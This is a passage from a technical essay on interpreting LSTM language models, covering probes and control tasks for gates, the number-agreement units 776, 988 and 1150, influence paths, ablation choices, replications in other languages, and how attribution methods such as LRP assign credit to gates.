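| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe's accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same probe can learn arbitrary labels almost as well. Comparing components by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The cell state's small lead over the gates could reverse in the same way, but we can't tell because Giulianelli and colleagues used no control task.

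Control tasks, which Barez and colleagues still present as a baseline for probes in their 2026 survey, are not very well suited to probes for the subject's grammatical number. Belinkov points out that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to assign random labels by position in a chain of reasoning instead of by word.

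*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions a more basic assumption, that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, because the network's vectors may help too. The paper's new kind of probe looked the least selective on a control task, although another test had suggested the opposite. The objection would matter for gates because they take the current word as direct input, so even a simple probe might identify the word and look up its label.

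Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, rather than favor simple ones, because it gives the closest estimate of how much information a vector contains. This approach is reasonable for showing that gates carry information, but it doesn't help establish whether the network uses that information.

A network can encode a property that its training gave it no reason to use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained LSTMs to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences with singular subjects. Because the subject's number never varied, it didn't help with the task. Yet a probe of the LSTMs' final hidden states identified the subject's number in new sentences with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for LSTMs trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The automatic filter used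 to select singular subjects agreed with the standard labels only about 88% of the time, so some plural subjects probably remained in the training data. Pretrained word embeddings explained part of the result. In a related comparison, starting with random embeddings instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 71.8% to 67.5%.

Researchers find the same gap in current language models between the information a model carries and the information it uses. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested the removal of three directions found by probes for capitulation, where a model gives in and changes its answer. The probes had scored 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Removing the first two directions had no effect on behaviour, although the first score was statistically significant. Removing the third reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. *Decodability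 is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in one model and found that the internal features most closely aligned with the probe were not those that most affected the model's output. Changing features that mattered only to the probe mainly changed the probe's reading.

### Nudging the cell and hidden states

Giulianelli and colleagues did test whether the language model uses the information their probes found, but only for h and c. They paused the model just after the subject and applied four new probes, one to h and one to c in each layer. They then shifted each vector slightly to bring its probe's answer closer to the correct number, and let the model continue. The test set had 41 original sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, made by replacing its words with random ones of the same grammatical type. The table shows how often the model preferred the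 right verb form.

| Sentences | Without the nudge | With the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense | 70.7% | 75.6% |

The first improvement is a net gain of three sentences, from 32 to 35, out of only 41 original sentences. The nonsense sentences provide stronger evidence, with a net gain of 18 out of 369. In one example, after "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model originally rated "suggest" slightly more probable than "suggests". After the nudge, it rated "suggests" clearly more probable, and its scores for the earlier words hardly changed.

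The experiment shows that changing h and c along the directions found by the probes affects the choice of verb. The researchers supplied the correct grammatical number, so the model didn't find its own mistakes. A comparison with random changes of the same size would have made the result more convincing, since random vectors had a surprisingly large effect on the Sokoban network.

Belinkov contrasts this result with a 2021 experiment by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties such as part of speech from a model's representations. Removing a property that a probe could easily detect didn't necessarily make the model much worse at predicting words. Both results can be true because a network may use only some of the properties that probes detect.

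After the nudge, the subject's number also became easier to read from the gates, although the researchers had not edited them. The equations make this likely, because every gate takes the edited hidden state as input at the next word, and the edited cell state affects the gates through later hidden states. A clearer signal in h should therefore produce a clearer signal in the gates, even if the network does not use it there.

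The gates could still have helped to produce the better verb choices. An edited hidden state can affect later steps only through the gates and candidates, whereas an edited cell state also carries over directly. To separate these routes, researchers could repeat the nudge while holding all later gates at their values from the unedited run. If the improvement remained, the changes in the gates would have been unnecessary. They could also insert the gate values from the nudged run into an unedited one. Giulianelli and colleagues did neither, so their intervention is evidence about h and c but not about the gates.

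### Carrying, using and storing

Saying that gates encode grammatical number could mean that they carry information about it, that the network uses that information there, or that the gates store it from one word to the next. The probes support the first claim, at least in sentences where the model gets the verb right.

For the network to use this information, the difference between the gate values for singular and plural subjects has to affect what happens later. The equations allow this, and a gate can even supply the content itself. Suppose a unit's forget gate is at 0 and its candidate is at 1 for every subject noun, while its input gate is at 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones. The cell then holds 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. The candidate was the same in both cases, so the distinction came entirely from the input gate. (How much credit each factor in such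 a product should get is a separate problem.)

A probe would score perfectly on both this input gate and the forget gate that moved only between 0.49 and 0.51. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the gate values or trace their effects on particular cells, as Lakretz and colleagues did for the units that carry grammatical number in this language model.

Gates don't store information over time, because a gate's previous value doesn't appear in the formula for its next one. Once the network has updated c and h, it could discard all the gate values without affecting any later step. If a probe detects a plural subject in the forget gates at five words in a row, the cell and hidden states must have carried that information between those words, unless each word itself showed that the subject was plural. A gate value can have a lasting effect, as when the input gate in the example wrote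 1 for a plural subject, but the record is then in the cell.

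## How do gate control and stored content work together in one trained network?

Lakretz and colleagues worked out how one trained LSTM, the English language model described earlier, handles number agreement, down to single units and some of the weights between them. Two units in the second layer store the subject's number while the network reads past other nouns. A third unit in that layer tracks whether the main verb is still to come. It has unusually strong connections to the gates of the two number units, so its content seems to set their gates.

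### Two units that carry number past another noun

The test sentences followed fixed templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The main template produced sentences like "The boy near the car greets the guy". Lakretz and colleagues repeated the tests with each of the network's 1,300 units set to zero in turn. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "little change" means a fall of less than 10 points.

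| Subject and second noun | Intact model | Unit 988 at zero | Unit 776 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy, car | 99.2 | little change | little change |
| boy, cars | 87.2 | 54.2 | little change |
| boys, car | 92.0 | little change | 48.0 |
| boys, cars | 99.0 | little change | 78.3 |

When the two nouns differ in number, the model depends on unit 988 for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones. Removing any other single unit did not consistently reduce accuracy to about chance (50%) on these sentences.

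The two units also matter without a competing noun if enough words separate the subject from the verb. With three words between them, as in "The boy openly and deliberately greets", removing unit 988 lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 82% for singular subjects, and removing unit 776 lowered it from 99.3% to 79.2% for plural subjects. When only one or two adverbs, or nothing, came between subject and verb, neither removal lowered accuracy by as much as 10 points.

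The constructed sentences were important for finding unit 988, because removing it made little difference on sentences from real text. Removing unit 776 reduced accuracy on those real sentences from 93.9% to 75.3%.

### The gates, word by word

In the four-step example, the unit stores the subject's number, holds it through the following words and outputs it just before the verb. Lakretz and colleagues compared this schedule with the recorded gate and cell values of units 776 and 988, averaged over the sentences of each type. Both units followed the schedule, except that at the word right after the subject, the input gate had fallen but was not yet closed.

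Lakretz and colleagues suggest that closing late may help with compound nouns. In "the boy scouts", the second noun carries the grammatical number, so a gate that closed immediately after "boy" would miss it. The delay does little harm in "The boy near the cars", because "near" has no number and the gate has closed by the time "cars" arrives. A simpler possible explanation is that the unit that seems to close the gate becomes active gradually from the subject onwards, so it may affect the gate less strongly at first.

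The input gates also help determine what the units store. Unit 988's input gate opens for singular subjects but not for plural ones, and the unit's candidate also differs between the two. Unit 776 does the reverse. In these units, the input gate responds to grammatical number itself and so helps create the difference that the cell stores, rather than only admitting a difference already present in the candidate.

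Each unit stores the grammatical number it tracks as a negative value. Its output weights form two separate groups, one for singular verb forms and one for plural forms, with signs that turn the negative value into support for the right form. Lakretz and colleagues found no such separation in two arbitrarily chosen comparison units.

### A third unit that sets the gates

To follow this schedule, the gates must respond to sentence structure, since "boy" and "cars" are both nouns but only one is the subject. Lakretz and colleagues therefore looked for units that track structure. They labelled each word with the number of phrases still open at that point. For example, in "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count reaches 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are".

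They trained a linear model to predict this count from the network's hidden values, using 4,033 word positions chosen so that the count did not simply rise with position in the sentence. The model explained about 85% of the variation in the count, and a small group of units had especially large weights in it. Setting the whole group to zero hurt agreement across an intervening noun more than zeroing random groups of the same size, although in one case the difference was only marginally significant.

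Unit 1150 in this group is easy to interpret. Its cell value rises from the subject to the main verb and then drops abruptly. This happens even when a relative clause puts another verb in between, so the unit isn't simply responding to the first verb after the subject.

Unit 1150's hidden value reaches the gates of units 776 and 988 at the next word. Lakretz and colleagues multiplied each incoming weight by the sending unit's highest hidden value, then calculated how many standard deviations each product was from the average (its z-score).

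| Connection from unit 1150 to | Forget gate | Input gate |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 776 (plural) | 8.1 | −16.2 |
| Unit 988 (singular) | 11.2 | −7.2 |

Because its weights to the number unit's forget and input gates have opposite signs, unit 1150 can help preserve the stored number until the verb and then allow it to change. Suppose the weights are +6 to the forget gate and −6 to the input gate, and the other inputs to each gate sum to zero. Before the verb, a hidden value of 0.7 in unit 1150 puts the forget gate at σ(4.2), about 0.99, and the input gate at about 0.01, so the number unit keeps its value and new nouns have little effect. After the verb, a hidden value of −0.5 puts the forget gate at about 0.05 and the input gate at about 0.95, so a new number can replace the old one. Lakretz and colleagues call these two signals a "remember flag" and an "update flag".

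The gates of unit 988 still keep and admit values, as the textbook account says. But to explain why they keep a value at "cars" and admit one at "boy", we also need to know what unit 1150 represents.

The number units also affect each other's gates. The weights from each unit to the other's input and forget gates are positive, and a unit's hidden value is negative while it stores a number. A unit that is storing a number therefore pushes the other's gates towards 0, which makes the network less likely to store "singular" and "plural" at the same time.

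The evidence that unit 1150 controls the gates is good but indirect. A z-score shows that a connection is unusual, but the other connections together could still outweigh it. If all 650 units in the layer were at full strength and pushed in random directions, their combined effect would typically be about 25 standard deviations, more than any connection in the table. Most units will be well below full strength, so the actual combined effect is smaller, but the weights alone can't rule out that it outweighs the effect of unit 1150.

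The single-unit ablations give another reason for caution, because setting unit 1150 to zero did not do damage comparable to removing unit 776 or 988. Other inputs may keep the gates at their usual values without it. Zero is also an ambiguous setting, since the unit is positive before the verb and negative afterwards. A better test would be to give unit 1150 its after-the-verb value while the model is still at "near". If the unit controls the gates, the input gates should open and the number of "cars" should replace the number of "boy".

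### The short-range number code

Removing unit 776 or 988 has little effect when the verb comes soon after the subject, because other units also represent number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear decoder to read the subject's number from the network's cell values at the subject, excluding units 776 and 988, and then tested it at later words. Each sentence had two nouns, one singular and one plural.

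They scored it by AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation of singular from plural subjects, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for getting every case backwards. The score stayed fairly high up to the second "the" and then fell to about 0 at the second noun. A score near 0 means the grammatical number is still clearly readable but belongs to the wrong noun. Decoders that used only unit 776 or only unit 988 still gave the right answer.

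In the second layer, Lakretz and colleagues found ten short-range units that switch to the grammatical number of each new noun. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing random groups of ten did.

The model therefore has two sources of number information at the verb. After "The boys near the car", unit 776 favours "greet" and the short-range units favour "greets". Lakretz and colleagues observed that the long-range units are almost always right, even when the model picks the wrong verb. They suggest that the short-range units may cause those errors.

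Earlier probes of the same model had trouble finding the subject's number when the model chose the wrong verb, which suggested that the information was gone. But a probe of a whole layer combines the long-range units with short-range units that hold the other noun's number, so it could fail even if unit 776 still encodes the subject's number correctly. However, the two studies used different sentences, and the observation about the long-range units is only qualitative.

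### Following the subject's number through the network

In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) studied the same model without removing anything. They averaged the input vectors of "boy" and "boys" to get a subject that was neither singular nor plural. They then moved gradually from this neutral vector to the real one and measured how the model's preference for the correct verb form changed. They used the chain rule to divide the total effect among all the paths through the gates, candidates, cell states and hidden states.

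One route always had the largest share of the positive influence:

```
subject → candidate (layer 1) → cell (layer 1) → hidden state (layer 1)
        → candidate (layer 2) → cell (layer 2), kept from word to word
        → hidden state (layer 2) → verb scores
```

The subject's grammatical number enters the second layer's cell immediately and stays there until the model predicts the verb. The table shows this route's share.

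| Sentence type | Number of routes | Singular subject | Plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| The boy near the car greets | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| The boy near the car kindly greets | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

A share of 10% is about 700 times what a route would get if all 6,946 had equal shares. But in the two longer types of sentence, 90% or more of the positive influence goes through other routes. Lu and colleagues conclude that these other routes are insignificant compared with the main one. That may be true of each route individually, but it is hard to reconcile with their combined share.

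No gate is a stop on the main route. The gates still decide how much gets through, because they set the strength of its links. For one unit, with everything else held fixed, the links in the second layer are:

```
candidate to cell:          ∂cₜ/∂gₜ   = iₜ
cell to next cell:          ∂cₜ/∂cₜ₋₁ = fₜ
cell to hidden state:       ∂hₜ/∂cₜ   = oₜ (1 − tanh²(cₜ))
```

The influence along the route is the product of its links. In "The boys near the car", three words follow the subject before the verb. Suppose the input gate is at 0.9 for "boys", the forget gate is at 0.95 for each of the next three words, and the output gate is at 0.9 for "car", where the cell value is −1. The product is 0.9 × 0.95³ × 0.9 × 0.42, about 0.29. If the forget gate falls to 0.1 at just one of the three words, the product drops to 0.03. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the route that the gates are unimportant.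 (How much of the credit for such a product should go to the gate is a separate question.)

The method is also unlikely to identify unit 1150. It measures the effect of changing "boy" to "boys", which does not alter whether a verb is still to come. If unit 1150 responds only to sentence structure, its value will be the same for both words, so none of the measured effect will pass through it, even if it strongly controls the gates.

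Lu and colleagues also traced the influence of the second noun, which follows the same kind of route but has a smaller effect. It tends to favour the right verb when the two nouns agree and the wrong verb when they don't. When the nouns disagree, units 776 and 988 carry more of this harmful influence than most units. So some information about the second noun's number seems to get into these units, even though their input gates keep most of it out.

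### Freezing everything except the subject's route

Lu and colleagues tested whether the main route is enough by letting the network compute only the candidates in both layers at the subject, with all other candidates and all gates fixed at their average values. In other tests, they kept only the second noun's candidates, or froze just one noun's candidates and ran the rest of the network normally. The table gives the fraction of correct verb choices, averaged over the four combinations of singular and plural.

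| Parts that still respond to the sentence | The boy near the car … | The boy near the car kindly … |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Only the subject's candidates | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Only the second noun's candidates | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Everything except the subject's candidates | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Everything except the second noun's candidates | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The main route is necessary for good performance on these sentences. Without the subject's candidates, the model mostly follows the second noun's number, and its accuracy is 0.77 for "The boy near the car" but only 0.36 for "The boy near the cars". Freezing the second noun's candidates improves on the model's original performance, because that noun can no longer cause errors.

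The route is only partly sufficient. Since guessing scores 0.5, an accuracy of 0.70 preserves a little over half of the model's advantage over chance on the shorter sentences. On the longer ones, 0.69 preserves about two fifths. (The full model's accuracies are lower than those Lakretz and colleagues reported for the same model and sentence types, so comparisons are safest within this table.)

How we interpret the frozen gates depends on how Lu and colleagues calculated the averages. They say they averaged "over all samples", but not whether they averaged each gate separately at each word. Suppose a number unit's input gate is at 1 for the subject and 0 for the next three words, while its forget gate is at 0 for the subject and 1 afterwards. If the averages are separate for each word, freezing these gates changes nothing, because the subject's candidate still enters at full strength and stays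 in the cell.

If each gate is held at its average over all four words, the input gate stays at 0.25 and the forget gate at 0.75. Only a quarter of the candidate enters the cell, and 42% of that remains three words later, so the signal falls to about a tenth of its normal strength. An accuracy of 0.70 would then be good evidence that the network can manage without precise gate timing.

Separate averages for each word seem more likely, because Lu and colleagues' notation treats a gate at each word as a distinct component. All sentences of one type have the same structure, so these averages would form a fixed schedule of gate values. On this reading, the test shows that the gates needn't respond to the particular sentence as long as the subject and verb are always in the same places, but the network might still need gate values that change from word to word.

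Unit 988's input gate normally opens for singular subjects and stays closed for plural ones. Averaging would still remove this distinction, because the gate's value at the subject would be somewhere in between for both. The candidate would then have to supply the whole difference between singular and plural, which may partly explain why accuracy falls from 0.87 to 0.70.

### Whether each unit serves only one number

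Lu and colleagues found the same two units as Lakretz and colleagues by a different method, which makes it much more likely that these units matter. But the two studies disagree about what the units do. In Lakretz and colleagues' ablations, each unit matters for only one grammatical number, and mainly over longer distances. In Lu and colleagues' influence study, both units rank near the top for singular and plural subjects alike, even when the verb comes right after the subject.

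Lu and colleagues suggest that ablation gave a misleading result because setting activations to zero assumes that zero is neutral between singular and plural. As a simplified example, suppose unit 988's hidden value just before the verb is −0.8 for singular subjects and 0 for plural ones. The table shows its value under three kinds of ablation.

| Change to the unit | Singular subject | Plural subject |
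|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | 0 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Set to its average | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Swap in its value for the other number | 0 | −0.8 |

Setting this unit to zero can't affect sentences with plural subjects, because it is already at zero for them. Setting it to its average would weaken the signal for singular subjects and add a weak, false singular signal for plural ones. So zero ablation will make such a unit seem to matter only for singular subjects, whether or not the network uses the unit's zero value to identify plural ones.

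The influence method starts from a neutral subject instead. If the unit is at about −0.4 for this subject, moving to a plural subject changes it to 0, which helps the plural verb. Both findings can therefore be correct. Unit 988 is strongly active only for singular subjects, but the difference between its singular and plural values is useful for both singular and plural verbs.

The disagreement about distance has a similar explanation. In short sentences, the network can do without unit 988 because the short-range units provide the same information, but unit 988 may still contribute when it is present. Lu and colleagues overstate the role of these two units when they call them the only important ones at short range, since removing the ten short-range units reduced accuracy on easy sentences.

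*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on newer language models, revisits the choice of ablation value. It points out that setting a component to zero removes both its average value and its variation around that average, while setting it to its average removes only the variation.

The choice matters more in some networks than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated units in seven language models by both methods. In five, the average activations were close to zero and the two methods gave almost the same pattern of damage, with correlations of at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where the averages were often clearly different from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Units 776 and 988 are more like those in GPT-2, because each is strongly negative for one grammatical number, which puts its average well below zero.

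An average can also be a value that the unit never takes, which is why *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) mainly uses patching, the swap in the last row of the table. Such a swap would be the most direct test of whether units 776 and 988 each matter for both singular and plural.

Researchers also disagree about which verb form the English model prefers by default. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that it may fall back on the plural, because forms such as "greet" are more common than forms such as "greets". Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, which divided the same model's verb predictions into contributions from each word and from the model's built-in constants. The plural verb depended strongly on its subject and the singular verb much less, so they described the singular as a default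 built into the weights.

The ablations don't clearly support a strong singular default in English. With unit 776 removed, the model still selected "greet" 48% of the time after "The boys near the car", even though a singular default and the short-range units would both favour "greets".

### The same circuit in other languages

Lakretz and colleagues mention in a footnote that their key findings about the English model held for other random starting weights and settings, which suggests that the circuit was not an accident of one training run. In a larger replication, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) studied 20 Italian models of the same design, 19 of which they trained themselves.

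In 19 of the 20 models, the most important unit had the expected gate pattern. The input gate opened at the subject and then closed until the verb, and the forget gate stayed high in between. In seven models, this unit stored singular and plural as values of opposite sign, and its input gate opened for both. Specialising in one grammatical number is therefore common but not necessary.

The Italian models also relied less on any one unit. In the most closely studied model, setting the top unit to zero reduced accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects followed by a singular noun, and from 98% to 95% for singular subjects followed by a plural noun. No single ablation reduced any of the 20 models to chance. With plural subjects, however, removing fewer than four units always reduced accuracy to chance, and removing more lowered average accuracy to about 10%. The Italian models therefore had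 a clear singular default, unlike the English model.

The researchers found similar units for grammatical gender, but they did not look for an Italian counterpart of unit 1150. The replication therefore covers the number-storing units and the timing of their gates, but not what controls that timing.

Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, come closer to replicating the controller. They trained eight French models and tested whether adjectives and participles agreed in gender with the right noun. Each model had one to five critical units. In the main model, two of these stored gender, and another, unit 958, tracked sentence structure.

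Setting unit 958 alone to zero disrupted agreement in long sentences and across other nouns, which is more direct evidence than Lakretz and colleagues had for unit 1150. But Sukumaran and colleagues did not trace unit 958's connections to the gates of the gender units, so we don't know whether it works the same way as unit 1150. They also found that ablations harmed agreement with feminine nouns much more than with masculine ones. They take this as a sign that masculine is the default, but the problem with zero ablation applies here too.

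Ozaki, Bhatt and Dillon (2025), in *A LSTM language model learns Hindi-Urdu case-agreement interactions*, studied agreement without looking for single units. They trained a model of the same design on Hindi, where case markers decide which noun the verb agrees with. The verb takes the subject's gender if the subject has no marker, and the object's gender if the subject has the marker "-ne" and the object has no marker.

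Ozaki and colleagues used linear classifiers to find directions in the hidden state that represent the "-ne" marker. They pushed the state to the opposite side along those directions, so that an unmarked subject would look marked. When neither noun had a marker, this reversed the model's choice of gender. The results were less clear in other cases, and they had not yet compared the effect with that of random directions.

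The Hindi result doesn't contradict the single-unit findings, because a direction can involve one unit or hundreds. The model's gates could plausibly use case, since it determines which of two stored genders the network needs at the verb, but nobody has yet checked whether they do.

### When two subjects need the same store

If the number unit's input gate protects a stored number by staying closed until the main verb, the unit can't store the number of a second subject that arrives in the meantime. In the Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues tested this prediction with sentences such as "The sons that the girl near the fathers loves avoid the farmer". The form of "loves" depends on the number of "girl", but at that point the number unit is still holding the plural from "sons", and the short-range units have switched to the plural from "fathers".

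As predicted, when the two subjects differed in number, the most closely studied model did worse than chance on the inner verb but better than chance on the outer verb, even though the outer verb is further from its subject. When the inner subject came directly before its verb, the model did better than chance on the inner verb too, presumably because the short-range units could help. When one clause finished before the next began, the number unit returned to around zero after the first verb and then stored the second subject's number, and the model made almost no errors. The 61 Italian speakers who took a similar test also found inner verbs harder than outer ones, but stayed slightly above chance on the hardest sentences.

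The failure fits the gate explanation well, but *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) reports a similar failure in transformers, which have no forget gates or cell states. A closed input gate may be why this LSTM fails, but it isn't necessary for a network to fail on such sentences.

A single LSTM unit can also hold the grammatical number of more than one noun if training requires it. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on an artificial language with many nested sentences. In one LSTM, unit 23 carried the numbers of three nouns at once. Its value varied most with the number of the noun that the next verb had to agree with, while smaller differences preserved the numbers of the other nouns. This worked when two words separated each noun or verb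 from the next, but with twelve words in between, the unit no longer kept the number of the first of two nouns clearly enough.

The equations allow a simple way for one cell to store the grammatical number of several nouns. Suppose the cell starts at 0, the forget gate is at 0.3 for every noun, and the input path adds 1 for a singular noun and −1 for a plural one. The cell holds 0.79 after singular, plural, singular, and 0.61 after plural, plural, singular. The first noun's number still makes a difference of 0.18, although the forget gate has been mostly closed twice since the network stored it.

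Here the forget gate shrinks the old value to leave room for a new one. It can't enlarge the old value again, because the gate never exceeds 1. To use the first noun's number at the last verb, the network has to subtract the later nouns' contributions through the input path and then amplify the small difference that remains, using the candidate or other units. None of the networks in the study, including some with an added memory stack, learned to handle sentences nested more deeply than those in their training data.

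## How much credit should an explanation give to a gate?

An attribution method divides a network's prediction among its inputs, scoring each word by how much it raised or lowered the result. Many of these methods work backwards from the output. In an LSTM, they reach products, such as a forget gate multiplied by a stored value, and need a rule for dividing the credit between the two factors. The LSTM equations don't include one, so the method's designers have to decide whether a gate receives any credit for a prediction.

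### Dividing one product

Suppose a forget gate at 0.9 multiplies a cell value of 2, leaving 1.8. The table shows four ways to assign credit for the 1.8. "Signal" means the value the gate multiplies, here the old cell value.

| Rule | Gate (0.9) | Signal (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Equal sharing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Proportional | 0.56 | 1.24 | 1.8 |
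| Signal only | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Gradient times input multiplies each factor by the rate at which the product changes with it. For a gate of 0.9 and a signal of 2, that rate is 2 for the gate and 0.9 for the signal, so each factor gets 1.8 and the total credit is twice the product. The proportional rule instead divides the 1.8 between gate and signal in the ratio 0.9 to 2. This rule works badly when the signal is negative. With a gate of 0.9 and a signal of −0.8, for example, the gate gets nine times the product and the signal gets minus eight times the product. A variant avoids this by using absolute values.

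Equal sharing is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. If both factors start at zero, the first one introduced adds nothing and the second adds 1.8, so each averages 0.9.

The starting point matters because a forget gate at zero isn't neutral: it erases the cell. If the gate starts at 0.5, the same averaging gives it 0.4 and the signal 1.4. If the gate starts at its actual value of 0.9, it gets 0 and the signal gets 1.8. This is the signal-only rule, in which the gate's value is fixed, whereas in equal sharing it is measured against a closed gate.

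### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the network's score for one answer and passes it back layer by layer as "relevance". The total relevance stays the same at each layer, apart from what goes to the biases. At a weighted sum, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added. If one input added 3 and another added 1, they get three quarters and one quarter of the relevance. Squashing functions pass relevance back unchanged.

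In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed the signal-only rule for products. They argued that the gate already had its effect when the network computed its answer. With the gate at 0.1 instead of 0.9, the product in the example would be 0.2, and much less relevance would reach the signal. The gate's value therefore affects the size of the scores, but the words that set the gate get no credit for that effect.

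Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, add that designers introduced gates to "control the flow of information" and "not to be information themselves". This reasoning turns the functional account of gates into a rule for assigning credit. They also give a mathematical argument, based on a linear approximation of the product of gate and signal around the nearest point where that product is zero. A sigmoid is never zero, so the product can be zero only where the signal is. The nearest such point keeps the gate at its actual value and changes only the signal, which therefore gets all the credit. This argument depends on the shapes of the two squashing functions, so it would hold whatever a trained gate had learned to do.

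*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compared the rules on two kinds of task. In the arithmetic tasks, LSTMs with one unit read a sequence of numbers and added or subtracted the two that arrived through a separate input channel. A good explanation should give all the relevance to those two numbers.

In the other task, an LSTM classified film reviews by sentiment. The researchers deleted up to three words from each correctly classified sentence, most relevant first, and measured the fall in accuracy. They scaled the results so that random deletion scores 0 and occlusion scores 100. Occlusion blanks out each word in turn and measures the change in the predicted probability.

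| Method | Relevance on the right numbers, addition (%) | Relevance on the right numbers, subtraction (%) | Word deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal only | 99.95 | 99.3 | 97 |
| LRP, equal sharing | 54.1 | 42.3 | −3 |
| LRP, proportional | 18.1 | 15.0 | 15 |
| LRP, proportional with absolute values | 18.0 | 15.1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 99.7 | 98.3 | 66 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9 | 49.4 | 92 |

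Signal only was clearly the best of the LRP rules, and equal sharing did no better on the reviews than deleting words at random. One likely reason for equal sharing's poor result is that an LSTM multiplies its cell by a forget gate at every step, and equal sharing gives the gate half of the remaining credit each time. If the gate stays at 1 for ten words, the cell keeps its whole value, but only about 0.1% of the credit gets back along the cell to the original write.

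Gradient times input did well on arithmetic despite its double counting. This may be because a sigmoid is almost flat when its gate is saturated, so hardly any credit passes back to the gate's inputs. In that case, the method gives nearly the same result as the signal-only rule.

The arithmetic tasks are a weak test of how to treat gates. The usual version of the adding problem has markers that show which numbers to add. Arras and colleagues left them out because it was unclear how much relevance a marker should get. But markers are the sort of input a network might use to control its gates, so the tasks leave out the case where the rules disagree most.

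The signal-only rule also did worse on arithmetic when the LSTM had more memory cells. In their 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues suggest that the gates of these larger networks may also hold the numbers' values. If so, the premise that gates don't carry information is false for these networks, and it may also be false for the language model whose gates reveal the subject's grammatical number.

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018), an independent study, tested explanation methods on subject–verb agreement and found signal-only LRP among the best. This task also favours methods that follow stored content, because the target word is a noun with the right number. It doesn't test whether a method finds whatever caused the gates to preserve that noun's number.

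### Contextual decomposition

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) makes the opposite choice. It treats gates as the means by which words interact, and its method, contextual decomposition, divides the gates' values as well as the signals. The researcher picks a phrase, and the method splits every cell and hidden value into a part due to the phrase alone and a part that involves anything outside it. To split a gate, the method averages over the possible orders of the gate's inputs, much as the Shapley value does.

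Take the product of 0.9 and 2 again. Suppose 0.5 of the gate's value comes from its bias, 0.3 from the phrase and 0.1 from the other words, while 1.5 of the cell's value comes from the phrase and 0.5 from the other words. The method then computes

```
phrase alone:      (0.5 + 0.3) × 1.5       = 1.2
everything else:   0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.5   = 0.6
```

Dividing only the signal would give the phrase 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. The difference of 0.15 is content from the phrase that the other words helped to keep, and contextual decomposition counts it as an interaction. Murdoch and colleagues split the input and forget gates this way but not the output gate, because splitting it did not improve their results.

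The method measures a negation by scoring a phrase such as "isn't very interesting" and subtracting the separate scores of the negation and the words it negates, which leaves a score for their interaction. In an LSTM trained on film reviews, these scores clearly separated negated praise from negated criticism. The method also rated "favorite" as positive in "used to be my favorite", while four other methods rated it negative or neutral.

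The method did poorly on the subtraction task, putting only about half of the relevance on the correct two numbers. Arras and colleagues suggest that dividing a saturated gate into a sum of parts is inaccurate. If they are right, the method is least reliable where gates act most like switches. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) uses this kind of error, the part that the decomposition can't separate, to measure how strongly words depend on each other.

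### Words that act only through a gate

A hypothetical one-unit network reads "great but dull" and uses the final cell value as its sentiment score. "Great" adds 1 to the cell and "dull" adds −1. "But" adds nothing and sets the forget gate to 0. The cell goes from 1 to 0 to −1, so the review counts as negative. Without "but", the score would be 0.

| Word | Signal-only relevance | Change in score due to the word |
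|---|---|---|
| great | 0 | 0 |
| but | 0 | −1 |
| dull | −1 | −1 |

The signal-only explanation correctly describes what the cell holds at the end. It leaves out why the cell no longer holds the praise, so a reader would conclude that "but" made no difference.

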